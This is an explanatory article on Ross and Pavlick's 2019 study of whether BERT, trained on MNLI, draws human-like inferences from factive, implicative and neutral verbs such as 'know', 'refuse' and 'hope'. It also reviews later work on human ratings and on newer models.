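# Ross and Pavlick's 2019 test of whether inference models understand verbs like "know" and "hope"

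## What "know" and "hope" imply, and how a model is tested on it

In *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, Ross and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, draws the same conclusions as people from sentences with verbs such as "know", "manage", "refuse" and "hope". They found that it broadly does, and that swapping one verb for another mostly shifts its predictions in the right direction. But people tend to treat what follows the verb as either true or false even where linguistic theory predicts no conclusion, and BERT does this more than people do.

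Someone who says "He does not know that the answer is 5" believes that the answer is 5, even though the sentence doesn't assert it. Replacing "know" with "think" removes this implication, because a speaker who says "He does not think that the answer is 5" may believe that the answer is 5, may believe that it is 7, or may have no idea.

A verb's complement is the clause or verb phrase it introduces, such as "that the answer is 5" here or "to win" in "hope to win." A verb is veridical in a given context if a reader can infer from that context that the complement is true. "Know" is veridical in the first sentence above, but "think" is not in the second. This inference concerns what the speaker believes, not what "he" believes.

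### Factive and implicative verbs

Linguists had sorted many of these verbs into classes by the early 1970s. Karttunen (1971), in *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions*, credits the term "factive verb" to Paul and Carol Kiparsky. Readers take the complement of a factive verb as true even when the verb is negated. "Mary realized that it was raining", "Mary didn't realize that it was raining" and "Did Mary realize that it was raining?" all commit the speaker to the rain. Linguists call this commitment a presupposition. Karttunen's working definition was that P presupposes Q if anyone who asserts, denies or questions P ought to believe Q, though he admitted that he was not happy with it. He also noticed that factive verbs don't all behave alike. "If I realize later that I was wrong, I will say so" leaves open whether the speaker was wrong, but replacing "realize" with "regret"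 commits the speaker to having been wrong.

Implicative verbs look like factives until someone negates them. "Sam managed to solve the problem" commits the speaker to Sam's having solved it, but "Sam didn't manage to solve the problem" commits the speaker to the opposite. Karttunen's explanation is that such a verb names a condition that alone decides whether the complement comes true. For "manage" the condition is enough skill, for "bother" it is making an effort, and for "happen" it is chance. If v is the verb and S its complement, two rules follow:

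- v(S) → S (the condition is sufficient)
- ¬v(S) → ¬S (the condition is necessary)

Verbs like "fail to" and "forget to" reverse the outcome, so v(S) → ¬S and ¬v(S) → S. Other verbs obey only one rule of a pair. "Attempt to" obeys only ¬v(S) → ¬S, because someone who didn't attempt to hide her feelings didn't hide them, but someone who did attempt it may not have succeeded. The arrow is weaker than logical implication. "John didn't manage to kiss Mary" implies that he didn't kiss her and also suggests that he tried, so we can't infer it from "John didn't kiss Mary" alone.

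### The two-part signature

A signature records these facts in two marks. The first shows what the verb implies about its complement in a positive context (the original sentence), and the second shows what it implies in a negative context, where the main verb is negated. The mark + means that the complement is true, − that it is false, and ◦ that nothing follows. Ross and Pavlick adapted this notation from the more explicit one in Karttunen's *Simple and Phrasal Implicatives* (2012).

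| Verb | Signature | Positive context | Negative context |
|---|---|---|---|
| know that | +/+ | "He knows that the answer is 5": the answer is 5 | "He does not know that the answer is 5": the answer is 5 |
| manage to | +/− | "I managed to pass": I passed | "I did not manage to pass": I did not pass |
| fail to | −/+ | "He failed to change my mind": he did not change it | "He did not fail to change my mind": he changed it |
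| refuse to | −/◦ | "She refused to dance": she did not dance | "She did not refuse to dance": nothing follows |
| hope to | ◦/◦ | "She hopes to win": nothing follows | "She does not hope to win": nothing follows |

Verbs like "hope to", with nothing in either position, are neutral verbs.

The signature depends on both the verb and its type of complement. "Ed forgot to close the door" implies that he did not close it (−/+), while "Ed forgot that the door was closed" presupposes that it was closed (+/+). Three marks in two positions give nine possible signatures, of which Ross and Pavlick use eight. The missing one is −/−, which would suit "pretend that", since both "Kim pretended that she had everything figured out" and its negation imply that she hadn't. Karttunen's 2012 paper gives signatures only to implicatives. Ross and Pavlick extended them to factives and to verbs in neither class,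 so a + in their scheme may stand for an entailment or a presupposition. This matters little for their purposes, since they ask only whether the complement is true.

The table's row for "refuse to" has ◦ in the second position, even though most people who hear "She did not refuse to dance" will picture her dancing. Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen (2006), in *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, chose ◦ because a speaker can take that implication back, so they don't count it as part of the verb's meaning. After "Ed did not refuse to participate", a speaker can add "He was not even eligible" without contradiction. But a speaker who says "Sheila didn't bother to come" can't then add that she came.

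An invited inference is a conclusion that hearers draw even though the sentence doesn't guarantee it. The term comes from Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky, whose example was "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars". Nearly everyone takes this "if" to mean "if and only if". In 1971 Karttunen noticed the same effect with verbs. "John's wooden leg didn't keep him from dancing with Mary" suggests that he danced with her, but the speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding "but her husband did". By 2012 Karttunen thought invited inferences were much more widespread than linguists had recognised, and mostly unstudied.

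### Natural language inference, MNLI and BERT

Researchers can test a model on these inferences using natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The labels for these three outcomes are entailment, contradiction and neutral, which correspond to the marks +, − and ◦. For example, the signature of "manage to" predicts contradiction for the premise "I did not manage to pass" and the hypothesis "I passed".

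The task also has an older name, recognizing textual entailment, and *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) notes that researchers often use the two names interchangeably. As Nairn and colleagues point out, the early PASCAL challenge had two labels instead of three because it counted "false" and "unknown" as one answer. That scoring gives a system no credit for distinguishing "She failed to win" from "She hoped to win", since the hypothesis "She won" follows from neither.

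MultiNLI (MNLI), which Adina Williams, Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman published in 2018, is a large dataset of such pairs from several genres of English. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise without using a semantics manual: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be true. Ross and Pavlick trained BERT on MNLI and also took their test sentences from it.

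Earlier systems that handled verbs like "refuse" mostly relied on hand-compiled dictionaries. Nairn and colleagues, for instance, went through 400 verbs on their first pass and found that about a third carried some implication. BERT had no such dictionary. Its developers first pretrained it by having it fill in missing words across a very large body of ordinary text. To fine-tune it for NLI, researchers add a small classifier that gives a probability for each of the three labels, then continue training the whole network on labelled pairs.

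In 2018 this approach was new and was replacing many earlier methods. *Looking for ELMo's Friends* (Bowman, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018) describes a recent surge of progress from pretraining on language modelling, with ELMo, a model slightly older than BERT, as its example. Ross and Pavlick used Google's released code with its default settings and removed from the training data the pairs they had used to build their test set. Anything BERT had learned about "refuse" therefore came from running text or from the crowdworkers' labels.

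The project began at the 2018 Frederick Jelinek Memorial Summer Workshop (JSALT), a six-week research camp at Johns Hopkins University. Alexis Ross, then at Harvard, and Ellie Pavlick, then at Brown, belonged to a team working on how neural networks represent sentence meaning. According to JSALT's *The Sentence Representation Learning Team* (2018), the team's plans included new methods for "linguistically sophisticated error analysis", a description that fits Ross and Pavlick's test.

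### Which answer is the right one

The verb's signature makes the pair "She did not refuse to dance" and "She danced" neutral, but an ordinary reader would probably call it entailment. Researchers have disagreed about which label is correct in cases like this since the task began, and Ross and Pavlick sort earlier work on veridicality into two camps on that basis.

The first camp holds that NLI should measure sentence meaning, which is what a sentence conveys by its words alone. Ross and Pavlick trace this position to a 2005 paper by Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch. Zaenen and her colleagues objected that the early datasets mixed real entailments with looser suggestions and knowledge of the world, and they wanted these kinds of inference kept separate.

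Christopher Manning replied in 2006, defending what Ross and Pavlick call speaker meaning, which is what a reader would conclude in context. His criterion is what "a human would be happy to infer from a piece of text". *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) quotes it and calls it probably the loosest definition of the task. The abstract of a talk he gave that April, *Robust Textual Inference* (2006), gives an example. From a report that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farm subsidies in Europe and the US, a system should conclude that the US has farm subsidies, but not that Bush abolished Europe's.

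The first view has much in its favor, because what an author's words commit her to is stable and can be computed for sentences that nobody has rated. Nairn and colleagues built a system that does this for stacked verbs, as in "Ed did not forget to force Dave to leave". "Forget to" is −/+, so its complement is true under negation, and Ed did force Dave. "Force to" is +/◦, so its complement is true in a positive context, and Dave left. Without the "not", the sentence implies that Ed did not force Dave. The second mark of "force to" is ◦, so nothing follows about whether Dave left. A short list of verbs is enough to work out such implications for an unlimited number of sentences, which a collection of human ratings cannot do.

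Ratings also make a model's successes harder to interpret. If a model predicts that a man who "did not refuse to speak" spoke, it may have learned something about "refuse", or it may only have learned that people in stories usually speak. Aaron White and his collaborators tested neural models on sentences with almost no content, such as "someone knew something", to rule out the second explanation. Researchers were still pursuing the lexical approach when Ross and Pavlick's paper appeared. In May 2019, Karttunen gave a seminar, *Training a Neural Model to Reason with Implicatives*, on a new corpus of premises, hypotheses and labels for teaching signatures to a neural network.

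People may also agree more when they judge by the text alone. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) took 642 sentences from FactBank, a news corpus whose annotators were told to judge that way, and asked ten crowdworkers per sentence whether they thought the event had happened or would happen. Agreement among FactBank's annotators was 0.81 by kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Among the crowdworkers it was 0.53 overall and only 0.25 for the "unknown" label, the one closest to ◦.

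However, the gap makes the disagreement look larger than it was. FactBank's annotators had a long manual with tests to apply, and de Marneffe and colleagues had chosen a sample with many of the corpus's "probable" and "possible" events, which are hard to label. Much of the disagreement was also about the degree of certainty, and agreement rose to 0.66 when the labels were merged into positive, negative and unknown.

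The best argument for the other side comes from the same study. "Say" has a neutral signature, since people can say false things. But a reader who sees "United Widget said that its chairman resigned" in the *New York Times* will conclude that the chairman resigned, and will usually be right to. A system that answers "unknown" here matches the verb's signature but misses this reasonable inference. De Marneffe and colleagues also found such judgments consistent enough to model, with at least six of the ten workers choosing the same label for 78 percent of the sentences.

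Ross and Pavlick side with speaker meaning. They grant that the right approach to NLI is still an open question, but argue that the field had in practice already chosen by adopting datasets like MNLI, which favour natural judgments over strict guidelines. This is a weak argument about what NLI ought to measure, since a dataset can be popular because it is large and cheap to collect. It is a much better argument about how to judge BERT. A model that learned its labels from crowdworkers has had little chance to learn a linguist's distinction between what a sentence entails and what it only suggests, so marking it down for matching the crowdworkers' judgments would tell us little.

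This choice makes human ratings the standard for the whole study and treats the signatures as predictions that the ratings can support or contradict. Ross and Pavlick even want the model to reproduce people's biases. If raters conclude from "She did not refuse to dance" that she danced, BERT is right to answer "entailment", and the ◦ in the signature −/◦ is wrong.

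## What people inferred from 137 verbs

Ross and Pavlick collected human ratings for sentences from real texts and their negations. On average, the ratings matched the verbs' signatures, but they often differed on individual sentences.

### From MNLI sentences to rated pairs

The researchers searched MNLI for sentences with a verb followed by "to" and a verb phrase, or by "that" and a clause. They left out the telephone conversations because their automatic parses were poor. They also left out conditionals, passives such as "was intended to", and sentences that already contained a word like "never", because they wanted to do the negating themselves. They drew at most 40 of the remaining sentences for each verb, favouring short ones to reduce the raters' work.

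A program then turned each sentence into two premise-hypothesis pairs. It used MNLI's parse tree to extract the complement, changed the tense of the complement's verb to match the main verb where necessary, and used the result as the hypothesis in both pairs. For example, it paired the hypothesis "He did the same" with the original sentence, "He refused to do the same", and with its negation, "He did not refuse to do the same".

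Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, rated each pair from −2 (the hypothesis is definitely not true, given the premise) to 2 (definitely true). Ross and Pavlick deliberately gave no examples of the difference between a 1 and a 2, so raters had to decide for themselves how much common sense to use. Raters could also tick a box if a sentence made no sense. If even one rater did, Ross and Pavlick removed both pairs made from that sentence. They also dropped any verb left with fewer than four sentences.

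This left 137 verbs, 1,498 sentences and 2,996 pairs. The "1,500 sentence pairs" in the paper's abstract refers to the number of sentences, each of which yields two pairs. "Hope to" and "hope that" count as two verbs. The number of sentences varies by verb, with 36 for "refuse to" and four for "demand that". To measure agreement, Ross and Pavlick compared each rater's scores with the average of the other two raters' scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order, was 0.78 in positive contexts and 0.74 in negative ones.

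Averaging the three ratings gives each sentence a numerical version of a signature. "David Plotz failed to change my mind" scored −2.0/1.67, which fits the −/+ signature of "fail to". All three raters were certain that Plotz had not changed the speaker's mind. For the negated sentence, two raters chose 2 and one chose 1.

### The veridicality bias and the variation within verbs

The first departure from the signatures is what Ross and Pavlick call a veridicality bias, in which people often drew a conclusion where the signature has ◦, meaning that in theory the verb is neutral. Given "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise", people rated the inference that the GAO is unwilling at 1.7, and at −1.0 when the sentence said "has not indicated". Given "Most visitors prefer to linger in Formentera", they rated the inference that most visitors linger there at 1.3, and at −1.3 when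 the sentence was negated. They treated these neutral verbs as +/−, like "manage to". These are sensible guesses, since an agency usually knows whether it is willing to compromise and people on holiday mostly do what they prefer.

The second departure is that the same verb can get very different ratings in different sentences. The ratings within every signature span at least two of the scale's four points. "Everyone knows that the CPI is the most accurate" scored 1.7 both with and without negation, as a factive verb should. But "I know that I was born to succeed" scored 0.7, and "I do not know that I was born to succeed" scored 0.3. The low second score makes sense, because a speaker who denies knowing something can hardly be taking it for granted.

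Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, found more causes of this kind. They trained BERT on these ratings, rescaled to run from −3 to 3, and on others. They then took the 250 items from this dataset with the largest errors and identified what had probably led the raters to each judgment. Some differences depended on who was in a position to act. Raters inferred from "Hillary Clinton does not choose to stay at Trump Tower" that she doesn't stay there, but "He did not choose to be buried there" scored 0.5, presumably because a dead man can't decide where he is buried. Authority also affected the ratings. "Section 605(b) requires that the Chief Counsel gets the statement" scored 2.5, although people don't always do what is required of them. Jiang and de Marneffe attributed 33 of the 250 items to rater mistakes, including a score of 0.5 for a sentence beginning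 "I did not realize that John had fought with his mother".

### How much depends on the verb

Ross and Pavlick concluded from this variation that judgments of veridicality depend heavily on context, as de Marneffe and colleagues had argued in 2012. They expected building signatures into NLI systems to bring only small gains, and thought that modelling context might eventually make signatures unnecessary.

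Ross and Pavlick's main evidence was a regression predicting the ratings from the signature alone, which explained only about 11 percent of the variance. However, they report in a footnote that using the individual verb instead explained about 72 percent. This points to a different conclusion, that the verb is a good guide to the ratings even though the eight signature classes are not. The remaining 28 percent includes both the effect of context and the noise from having only three raters.

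Some of the improvement is automatic, since 137 categories will always fit better than eight. But 137 arbitrary groups of sentences would explain only about 9 percent of the variance by chance. Jiang and de Marneffe's figures also suggest that a verb's ratings are fairly close together. Among sentences with the same verb, complement type and polarity, the average variance was 0.64 on their stretched scale, or a standard deviation of about half a point on the original scale. They had already removed the items on which raters disagreed most, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

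It is hard to say more because Ross and Pavlick don't specify how they set up the regressions, including whether they pooled positive and negative contexts and whether the inputs marked which was which. "The man managed to stay on his horse" scored 2 and its negation −1.67. A regression given only the signature +/− must predict the same rating for both, so it would do badly even if the classes were perfect. A regression given only the verb would have the same problem, and since so many of these verbs change sign under negation, it could hardly have reached 72 percent. Either both regressions took negation into account, or they differed in some way that makes the two percentages hard to compare.

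The verb's share reflects the verb's typical context as well as its meaning, since "require" tends to occur with laws and "prefer" with people. Even so, these numbers are evidence against sorting verbs into eight classes, not against using a dictionary at all. A dictionary with a separate numerical score for each verb might predict the ratings well.

### Mislabelled verbs and other explanations of the bias

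The bias is a gap between ratings and signatures, so wrong signatures could have caused it. Ross and Pavlick took the signatures from a hand-made dictionary of factive and implicative verbs and labelled every verb missing from it ◦/◦. This default label applies to 93 of the 137 verbs and 935 of the 1,498 sentences.

Some of these labels are clearly wrong. "Happen to" is +/− in the paper's table of examples but neutral in its list of verbs. "See that" is factive in the list, while "saw that" is neutral. The list also has separate entries for "feel that" and "felt that", so the software probably failed to recognise some past-tense forms and then found no dictionary entry for them. Jiang and de Marneffe assign different signatures to two more verbs listed as neutral, +/+ for "continue to" and −/− for "pretend to", although they note that people's ratings often differ from these signatures too.

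Mislabelling can't be the whole explanation, though. These four verbs account for only 37 of the 935 neutral sentences, and even three times as many would make up only about an eighth of them. Most of the other verbs on the list, such as "say that", "believe that" and "want to", are neutral under any standard analysis.

Neg-raising probably explains part of what remains. Many people read "I don't think it rained" as "I think it did not rain", so if they trust the speaker, they conclude that it didn't rain. But only 94 of the neutral sentences use the most familiar neg-raising verbs in the list ("think", "believe", "want", "seem", "appear" and "expect"), and "indicate" isn't one of those verbs. Neg-raising also can't explain the bias in positive contexts, which have no negation to reinterpret. Kane, Gantt and White studied neg-raising and veridicality together across English clause-embedding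 verbs, using large collections of ratings for each.

A third possibility is that people were judging the content of the sentences and paying little attention to the verbs. The MegaVeridicality collection can help test this because its sentences have almost no content. *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (White, Rudinger and colleagues, 2018) expanded the collection to 3,938 sentences, half of them negated, and used it to test neural models. Ten people read each sentence, such as "Someone didn't know that a particular thing happened", and answered "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no" to a question like "Did that thing happen?"

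Jiang and de Marneffe compared these answers with signatures for the 618 items whose verbs had an entry in Karttunen's 2012 paper, so none of the signatures were default labels. Ratings and signatures agreed overall, but many items with an expected ◦ had ratings that didn't match it. "A particular person didn't refuse to do a particular thing" scored 2.1 out of 3, so most people concluded that the person did it. The bias therefore appears even when the sentence has almost no content and the signature comes from a linguist. The mismatches they highlight involve verbs with ◦ in only one position, like "refuse to", so this is better evidence for those verbs than for fully neutral ones like "hope to".

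The averages also hide disagreement between raters. Jiang and de Marneffe dropped 250 of Ross and Pavlick's items, about 8 percent of the pairs, because at least two of the three raters had given scores with opposite signs. On the original scale, "White ethnics have ceased to be the dominant force in urban life" received −2, 1 and 2. The average is close to zero, which looks like ◦, but no rater chose zero. Perhaps some raters were thinking of the present and others of the past. Counting such an average as neutral makes people look more cautious than they were. Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski examined disagreements like this in another 2019 paper.

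### Graded verbs or discrete readings

Linguists have since used this dataset and others to ask whether factive verbs form a class at all. For their 2022 study, *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser ran six experiments on 20 predicates, each combined with the same 20 complement clauses. Linguists usually call five of these predicates factive: "know", "see", "discover", "reveal" and "be annoyed".

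Two of the experiments tested presupposition. Participants imagined overhearing a question at a party, such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?", and judged whether the speaker was certain that Julian dances salsa. One group answered on a sliding scale and the other with yes or no. The factive predicates scored high, but there was no gap between them and the rest. "Acknowledge", "hear" and "inform" scored at least as high as "reveal" and "discover".

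The other four experiments tested entailment, because many linguists require a factive verb to entail its complement as well as presuppose it. Participants judged either whether the complement followed from the sentence or whether adding a denial was contradictory, as in "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake, but he didn't". Degen and Tonhauser counted a complement as entailed if its ratings were not reliably lower than those of control sentences with clear entailments or contradictions. In the sliding-scale version of the first test, only "prove" and "be right" qualified, and these were among the weaker predicates for presupposition. In the yes-or-no version, "know", "see", "discover" and "confirm" also qualified. None of the 20 predicates passed the contradiction test.

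They found the same pattern in Ross and Pavlick's ratings. Of the 78 verbs that take "that", none averaged the full 2 in positive contexts. "Know" averaged 1.5 in positive contexts and 0.8 under negation. A perfect average is a very strict test of entailment, since a single rating of 1 is enough to fail it. But relaxing the threshold didn't produce a neat class either. Fifteen verbs scored at least as high as "know" in positive contexts. Even among those that also averaged at least 0.3 under negation, the negated averages ranged from 0.3 for "admit" to 1.1 for "notice" and "realize".

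Degen and Tonhauser also compared two statistical models of their own presupposition ratings. One only distinguished factive from nonfactive predicates, and the other treated each predicate separately. The second model did better, even with a penalty for its greater complexity. This matches the gap between 11 and 72 percent in the earlier regressions, where the individual verb predicted far more than its class.

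But an average halfway up the scale may mean that everyone is moderately sure, or that some people are certain while others draw no conclusion. Grove and White try to distinguish these possibilities in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge in gradient inference*. They compare the second to the ambiguity in "My uncle is running the race", where the uncle may be a competitor or the organiser. If half of the readers choose each meaning, their average answer to a question about his managerial skills will fall in the middle, even though few people gave a middling answer.

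They fitted four models to ratings that Degen and Tonhauser had published in 2021 for the same 20 predicates. In that experiment, each question came with a background fact that made the complement more or less likely. The models differed in whether they treated the verb's contribution as discrete (on a given occasion the reader either draws the factive inference or doesn't) or graded, and in whether they treated the contribution of world knowledge as discrete or graded. The best model combined discrete verbs with graded world knowledge. The worst treated both as graded. It predicted a smooth spread of answers, but for many predicates people avoided the middle of the scale.

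The same model performed best on three new sets of ratings. One set came from repeating the experiment with 288 people. The other two came from about 50 people each, with the complement replaced by "a particular thing happened" or "X happened". The predicates' average ratings in the "particular thing" version correlated at 0.97 with the original ones. This is good evidence that differences between verbs don't depend mainly on the content of the sentences around them, and it counts against the stronger claim that context could make information about verbs unnecessary. The University of Rochester announced the paper's publication in *Natural Language Semantics* in March 2026.

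Grove and White agree with Degen and Tonhauser that none of these predicates is factive every time someone uses it, but the two pairs disagree about what happens on a single occasion. Grove and White's result doesn't explain why a verb has two readings, which could come from two senses, two sentence structures or differences in what the conversation is about. Grove and White think classes of verbs exist, and cite Kane and colleagues, who found fifteen, including several factive ones. Verbs of emotion such as "love" and "hate" belonged to the most clearly factive classes, while "know" and "realize" fell into classes with weaker inferences.

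Grove and White didn't fit their models to Ross and Pavlick's ratings, and three ratings per pair are too few to show whether people split into two groups. The average of 0.3 for "I do not know that I was born to succeed" could come from three people's mild doubt, or from one confident "yes" and two less certain answers.

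## Where BERT agreed with people and where it diverged

Ross and Pavlick gave BERT the same 2,996 pairs that people had rated. BERT ranked the sentences in roughly the same order as people did, but its labels matched theirs less than half the time.

### Comparing labels with ratings

BERT gives a probability for each label, while people's average ratings lie between −2 and 2. To compare them, Ross and Pavlick turned BERT's output into a single score between −1 and 1 by subtracting the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. They also turned people's averages into labels by dividing the scale into three equal bins. An average below −2/3 counts as contradiction, one of 2/3 or more counts as entailment, and anything else counts as neutral.

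Here is how this works for the hypothesis "She won". All the numbers are invented.

| Premise | Average rating | People's label | BERT: entailment / neutral / contradiction | BERT's score | BERT's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She managed to win | 2.0 | entailment | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.97 | entailment |
| She hoped to win | 0.3 | neutral | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.88 | entailment |
| She tried to win | 0.0 | neutral | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.60 | entailment |
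| She failed to win | −2.0 | contradiction | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.98 | −0.97 | contradiction |

BERT's scores put the four sentences in the same order as people's ratings, so the rank correlation is 1. But two of the four labels are wrong, so the accuracy is 0.5. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can score sentences in the middle of the scale much too close to "true" without changing the correlation, provided the order is the same.

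The bins also aren't quite symmetrical in practice, because the average of three whole-number ratings can fall exactly on a boundary. Ratings of 1, 1 and 0 count as entailment, but ratings of −1, −1 and 0 count as neutral.

### Accuracy by type of verb

BERT's overall accuracy was 0.34 in positive contexts and 0.44 in negative ones. Random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time, so BERT did no better than chance in positive contexts. Its rank correlations with people's ratings were much better, at 0.63 and 0.57, though still below the 0.78 and 0.74 that individual raters reached against the average of the other two.

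| Signature | Example verbs | Sentences | Accuracy, positive | Correlation, positive | Accuracy, negative | Correlation, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +/+ | realize that, know that | 212 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| +/− | manage to, begin to | 100 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| −/+ | forget to, fail to | 25 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| ◦/+ | suspect that, explain that | 63 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
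| ◦/− | attempt to | 28 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| −/◦ | refuse to, decline to | 55 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| +/◦ | show that, confirm that | 80 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| ◦/◦ | try to, hope to | 935 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The neutral verbs in the last row make up 62 percent of the sentences and lower the overall accuracy in positive contexts. Without them, accuracy would be about 0.55 in positive contexts and 0.42 in negative ones.

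BERT did best where the signature has a −. Its accuracy was 0.71 to 0.93 there, 0.29 to 0.62 where the signature has a +, and 0.02 to 0.54 where it has a ◦. Ross and Pavlick point out that people's own ratings follow the signatures closely in the − cases, so BERT had less to get wrong.

The correlations within each row are mostly lower than the overall ones. In negative contexts, no row reaches the overall 0.57. This suggests that much of BERT's success in ordering the sentences came from separating verb types, for example placing "refuse to" below "manage to". It was worse at ordering sentences with the same type of verb. Among factive verbs in positive contexts, where nearly everything should be true, the correlation was only 0.17.

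BERT's accuracy on factive verbs fell from 0.62 to 0.29 under negation. However, people's average ratings for many negated factives are close to the 2/3 boundary, so some of these errors may be due more to where the boundary falls than to a real difference in interpretation.

The boundary can't explain the result for "refuse to" and similar verbs. BERT's label matched people's in 93 percent of the positive sentences, but in only about one of the 55 negated ones. People usually infer from "did not refuse to" that the person did the thing. The accuracy figure doesn't show which label BERT gave instead. "Neutral" would agree with the signature, whereas "contradiction" would suggest that BERT had responded to "refuse" but not to the negation.

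### The amplified bias

Ross and Pavlick attribute BERT's low accuracy for neutral verbs in positive contexts to an exaggerated form of the human veridicality bias. People only leaned towards "true", while BERT predicted entailment with near certainty. In positive contexts generally, it nearly always gave its chosen label a probability above 99 percent. Its predictions for negated sentences varied more and were closer to the spread of human ratings.

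This explanation fits the neutral verbs only if the human bias is fairly mild. If BERT answered "entailment" to almost all of those sentences, an accuracy of 0.21 means the average human rating reached 2/3 for only about a fifth of them. For most of the rest, people must have leaned towards "true" too weakly to count as entailment, or not at all.

A general preference for entailment probably explains only part of BERT's behavior, because it is harder to reconcile with the results for factive verbs. People's ratings for "know" averaged 1.5 in positive contexts, well inside the entailment bin, and a model that always answered "entailment" should do much better than 0.62 on verbs like that. BERT must have given a different answer for many of these sentences, unless people's averages fell short of 2/3 far more often than the figure for "know" suggests.

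Comparing BERT's confidence with people's ratings is also a problem, because a probability of 0.99 means that BERT is almost sure which label is right, not that the complement is almost certainly true. If three raters all give a sentence a 1, the average is only halfway between "don't know" and "definitely true", but a model would be right to be confident that the label is entailment, because all three lean that way. Training on MNLI encourages this confidence by rewarding the model for putting as much probability as possible on the given label. BERT's near certainty is therefore weak evidence of an amplified bias. The mismatched labels are better evidence, because they don't depend on how confident BERT was.

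### Training BERT on the ratings

Jiang and de Marneffe avoided this problem by training BERT to predict the average ratings directly, on their scale from −3 to 3. They trained it on 1,100 of the items and tested it on another 1,100, with a similar mix of verbs in each set. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.87, and the average error was 0.61, or about 0.4 on the original scale. The test was somewhat easier than the 2019 one because they had removed the items on which raters disagreed most.

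BERT can therefore learn most of the pattern in these ratings, and its poor accuracy in 2019 reflects what it had learned from MNLI more than a limit on what it could learn. When BERT was trained on this dataset alone in the final stage, the correlation was 0.867 whether or not it had first been trained on MNLI.

But the retrained model relied heavily on what was typical for each verb. Among items with the same verb, complement type and polarity, its predictions had an average variance of 0.19, compared with 0.64 for people's ratings. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because three raters' scores vary randomly in ways no model could predict, and Jiang and de Marneffe averaged the predictions over several training runs. The individual errors show that BERT also missed real differences between sentences.

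One speaker in the dataset was "convinced that they would fetch up at the house in Soho", then added "but it appears I was mistaken". People rated the complement −2, but BERT predicted 0.98. Its predictions for all the positive sentences with "convinced" were between 0.7 and 1.9, which is reasonable for a typical sentence with that verb but not for one in which the speaker admits being wrong.

Jiang and de Marneffe measured this tendency by comparing each item's rating with the average rating for training items of the same kind. For each point of difference, BERT's error grew by 0.47 of a point, more than in any of the other five datasets they analysed this way. But if BERT had always predicted the verb's average, its error would have grown by a full point, so it must have picked up some information from the rest of the sentence. The paper's claim that BERT "fails on pragmatics" is therefore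 a little too strong for this dataset.

The 250 largest errors had several causes. In 129 of them, or 52 percent, people had relied on something beyond the verb's usual meaning:

- how likely the event was in the first place (32 items)
- the surrounding words, as in the "mistaken" example (29)
- whether the subject was in a position to bring the event about (26)
- what question the sentence seemed to be answering (20)
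- the subject's authority or credibility (14)
- tense or aspect (8), as in "She had meant to warn Mr. Brown", which suggests that she didn't warn him

In the largest group, 88 items, people's judgment agreed with the verb's signature and BERT got it wrong. "See that" is factive, and people concluded from "He did not see that Manning had glanced at him" that Manning had glanced, giving it a rating of 2, while BERT predicted 0.47. BERT's training sentences with "did not see that" had ratings from −2 to 2, and it seems to have predicted something near their average. A dictionary of signatures would have given the right answer in all 88 cases, which counts against Ross and Pavlick's view that such dictionaries have little left to add.

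Larger models trained on standard inference data had similar trouble. For *NOPE* (2021), Parrish, Schuster and colleagues collected naturally occurring sentences with ten kinds of expression that trigger presuppositions, along with the two sentences before each. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors to BERT, after training them on MNLI and three other datasets. When people drew the same inference from a sentence and its negation, both models were right about 89 percent of the time. When negation cancelled the inference for people, the models' accuracy on the negated sentences was about 32 percent. On items that people had labelled neutral, their accuracy was 39 percent. Some of these inferences differ from those in the 2019 test. For "manage to", the hypothesis in *NOPE* was that someone had tried, not that they had succeeded.

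### Large language models

No known study has tested models from 2026 on Ross and Pavlick's sentences. The evidence on newer models comes from related tasks, most of which test something else.

The test closest to Ross and Pavlick's is in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023), which examines whether models distinguish factive from non-factive verbs. They started with 100 easy pairs, such as a premise saying that a princess had given birth and a hypothesis saying that someone had. They then put the premise after a factive expression ("We are happy that...") or a non-factive one ("I hope..."). The factive expression should leave the answer as entailment, while the non-factive one should change it to neutral. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered "entailment" for all the pairs with factive expressions, but also for 97 percent of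 those with non-factive ones.

GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT answered "entailment" for 51 and 57 percent of the non-factive pairs. LLaMA 2 answered "neutral" for 65 percent, but it had already done so for 61 percent before the researchers added the verb, so the verb can't explain most of its correct answers. GPT-4 did better on a set of pairs where the hypothesis was a less specific version of the premise, such as "pansies" instead of "blue and purple pansies". Adding a non-factive verb to these pairs reduced its entailment answers from 70 to 44 percent. The researchers didn't test implicative verbs or negated non-factive ones, so their results don't show how these models would handle "did not refuse to".

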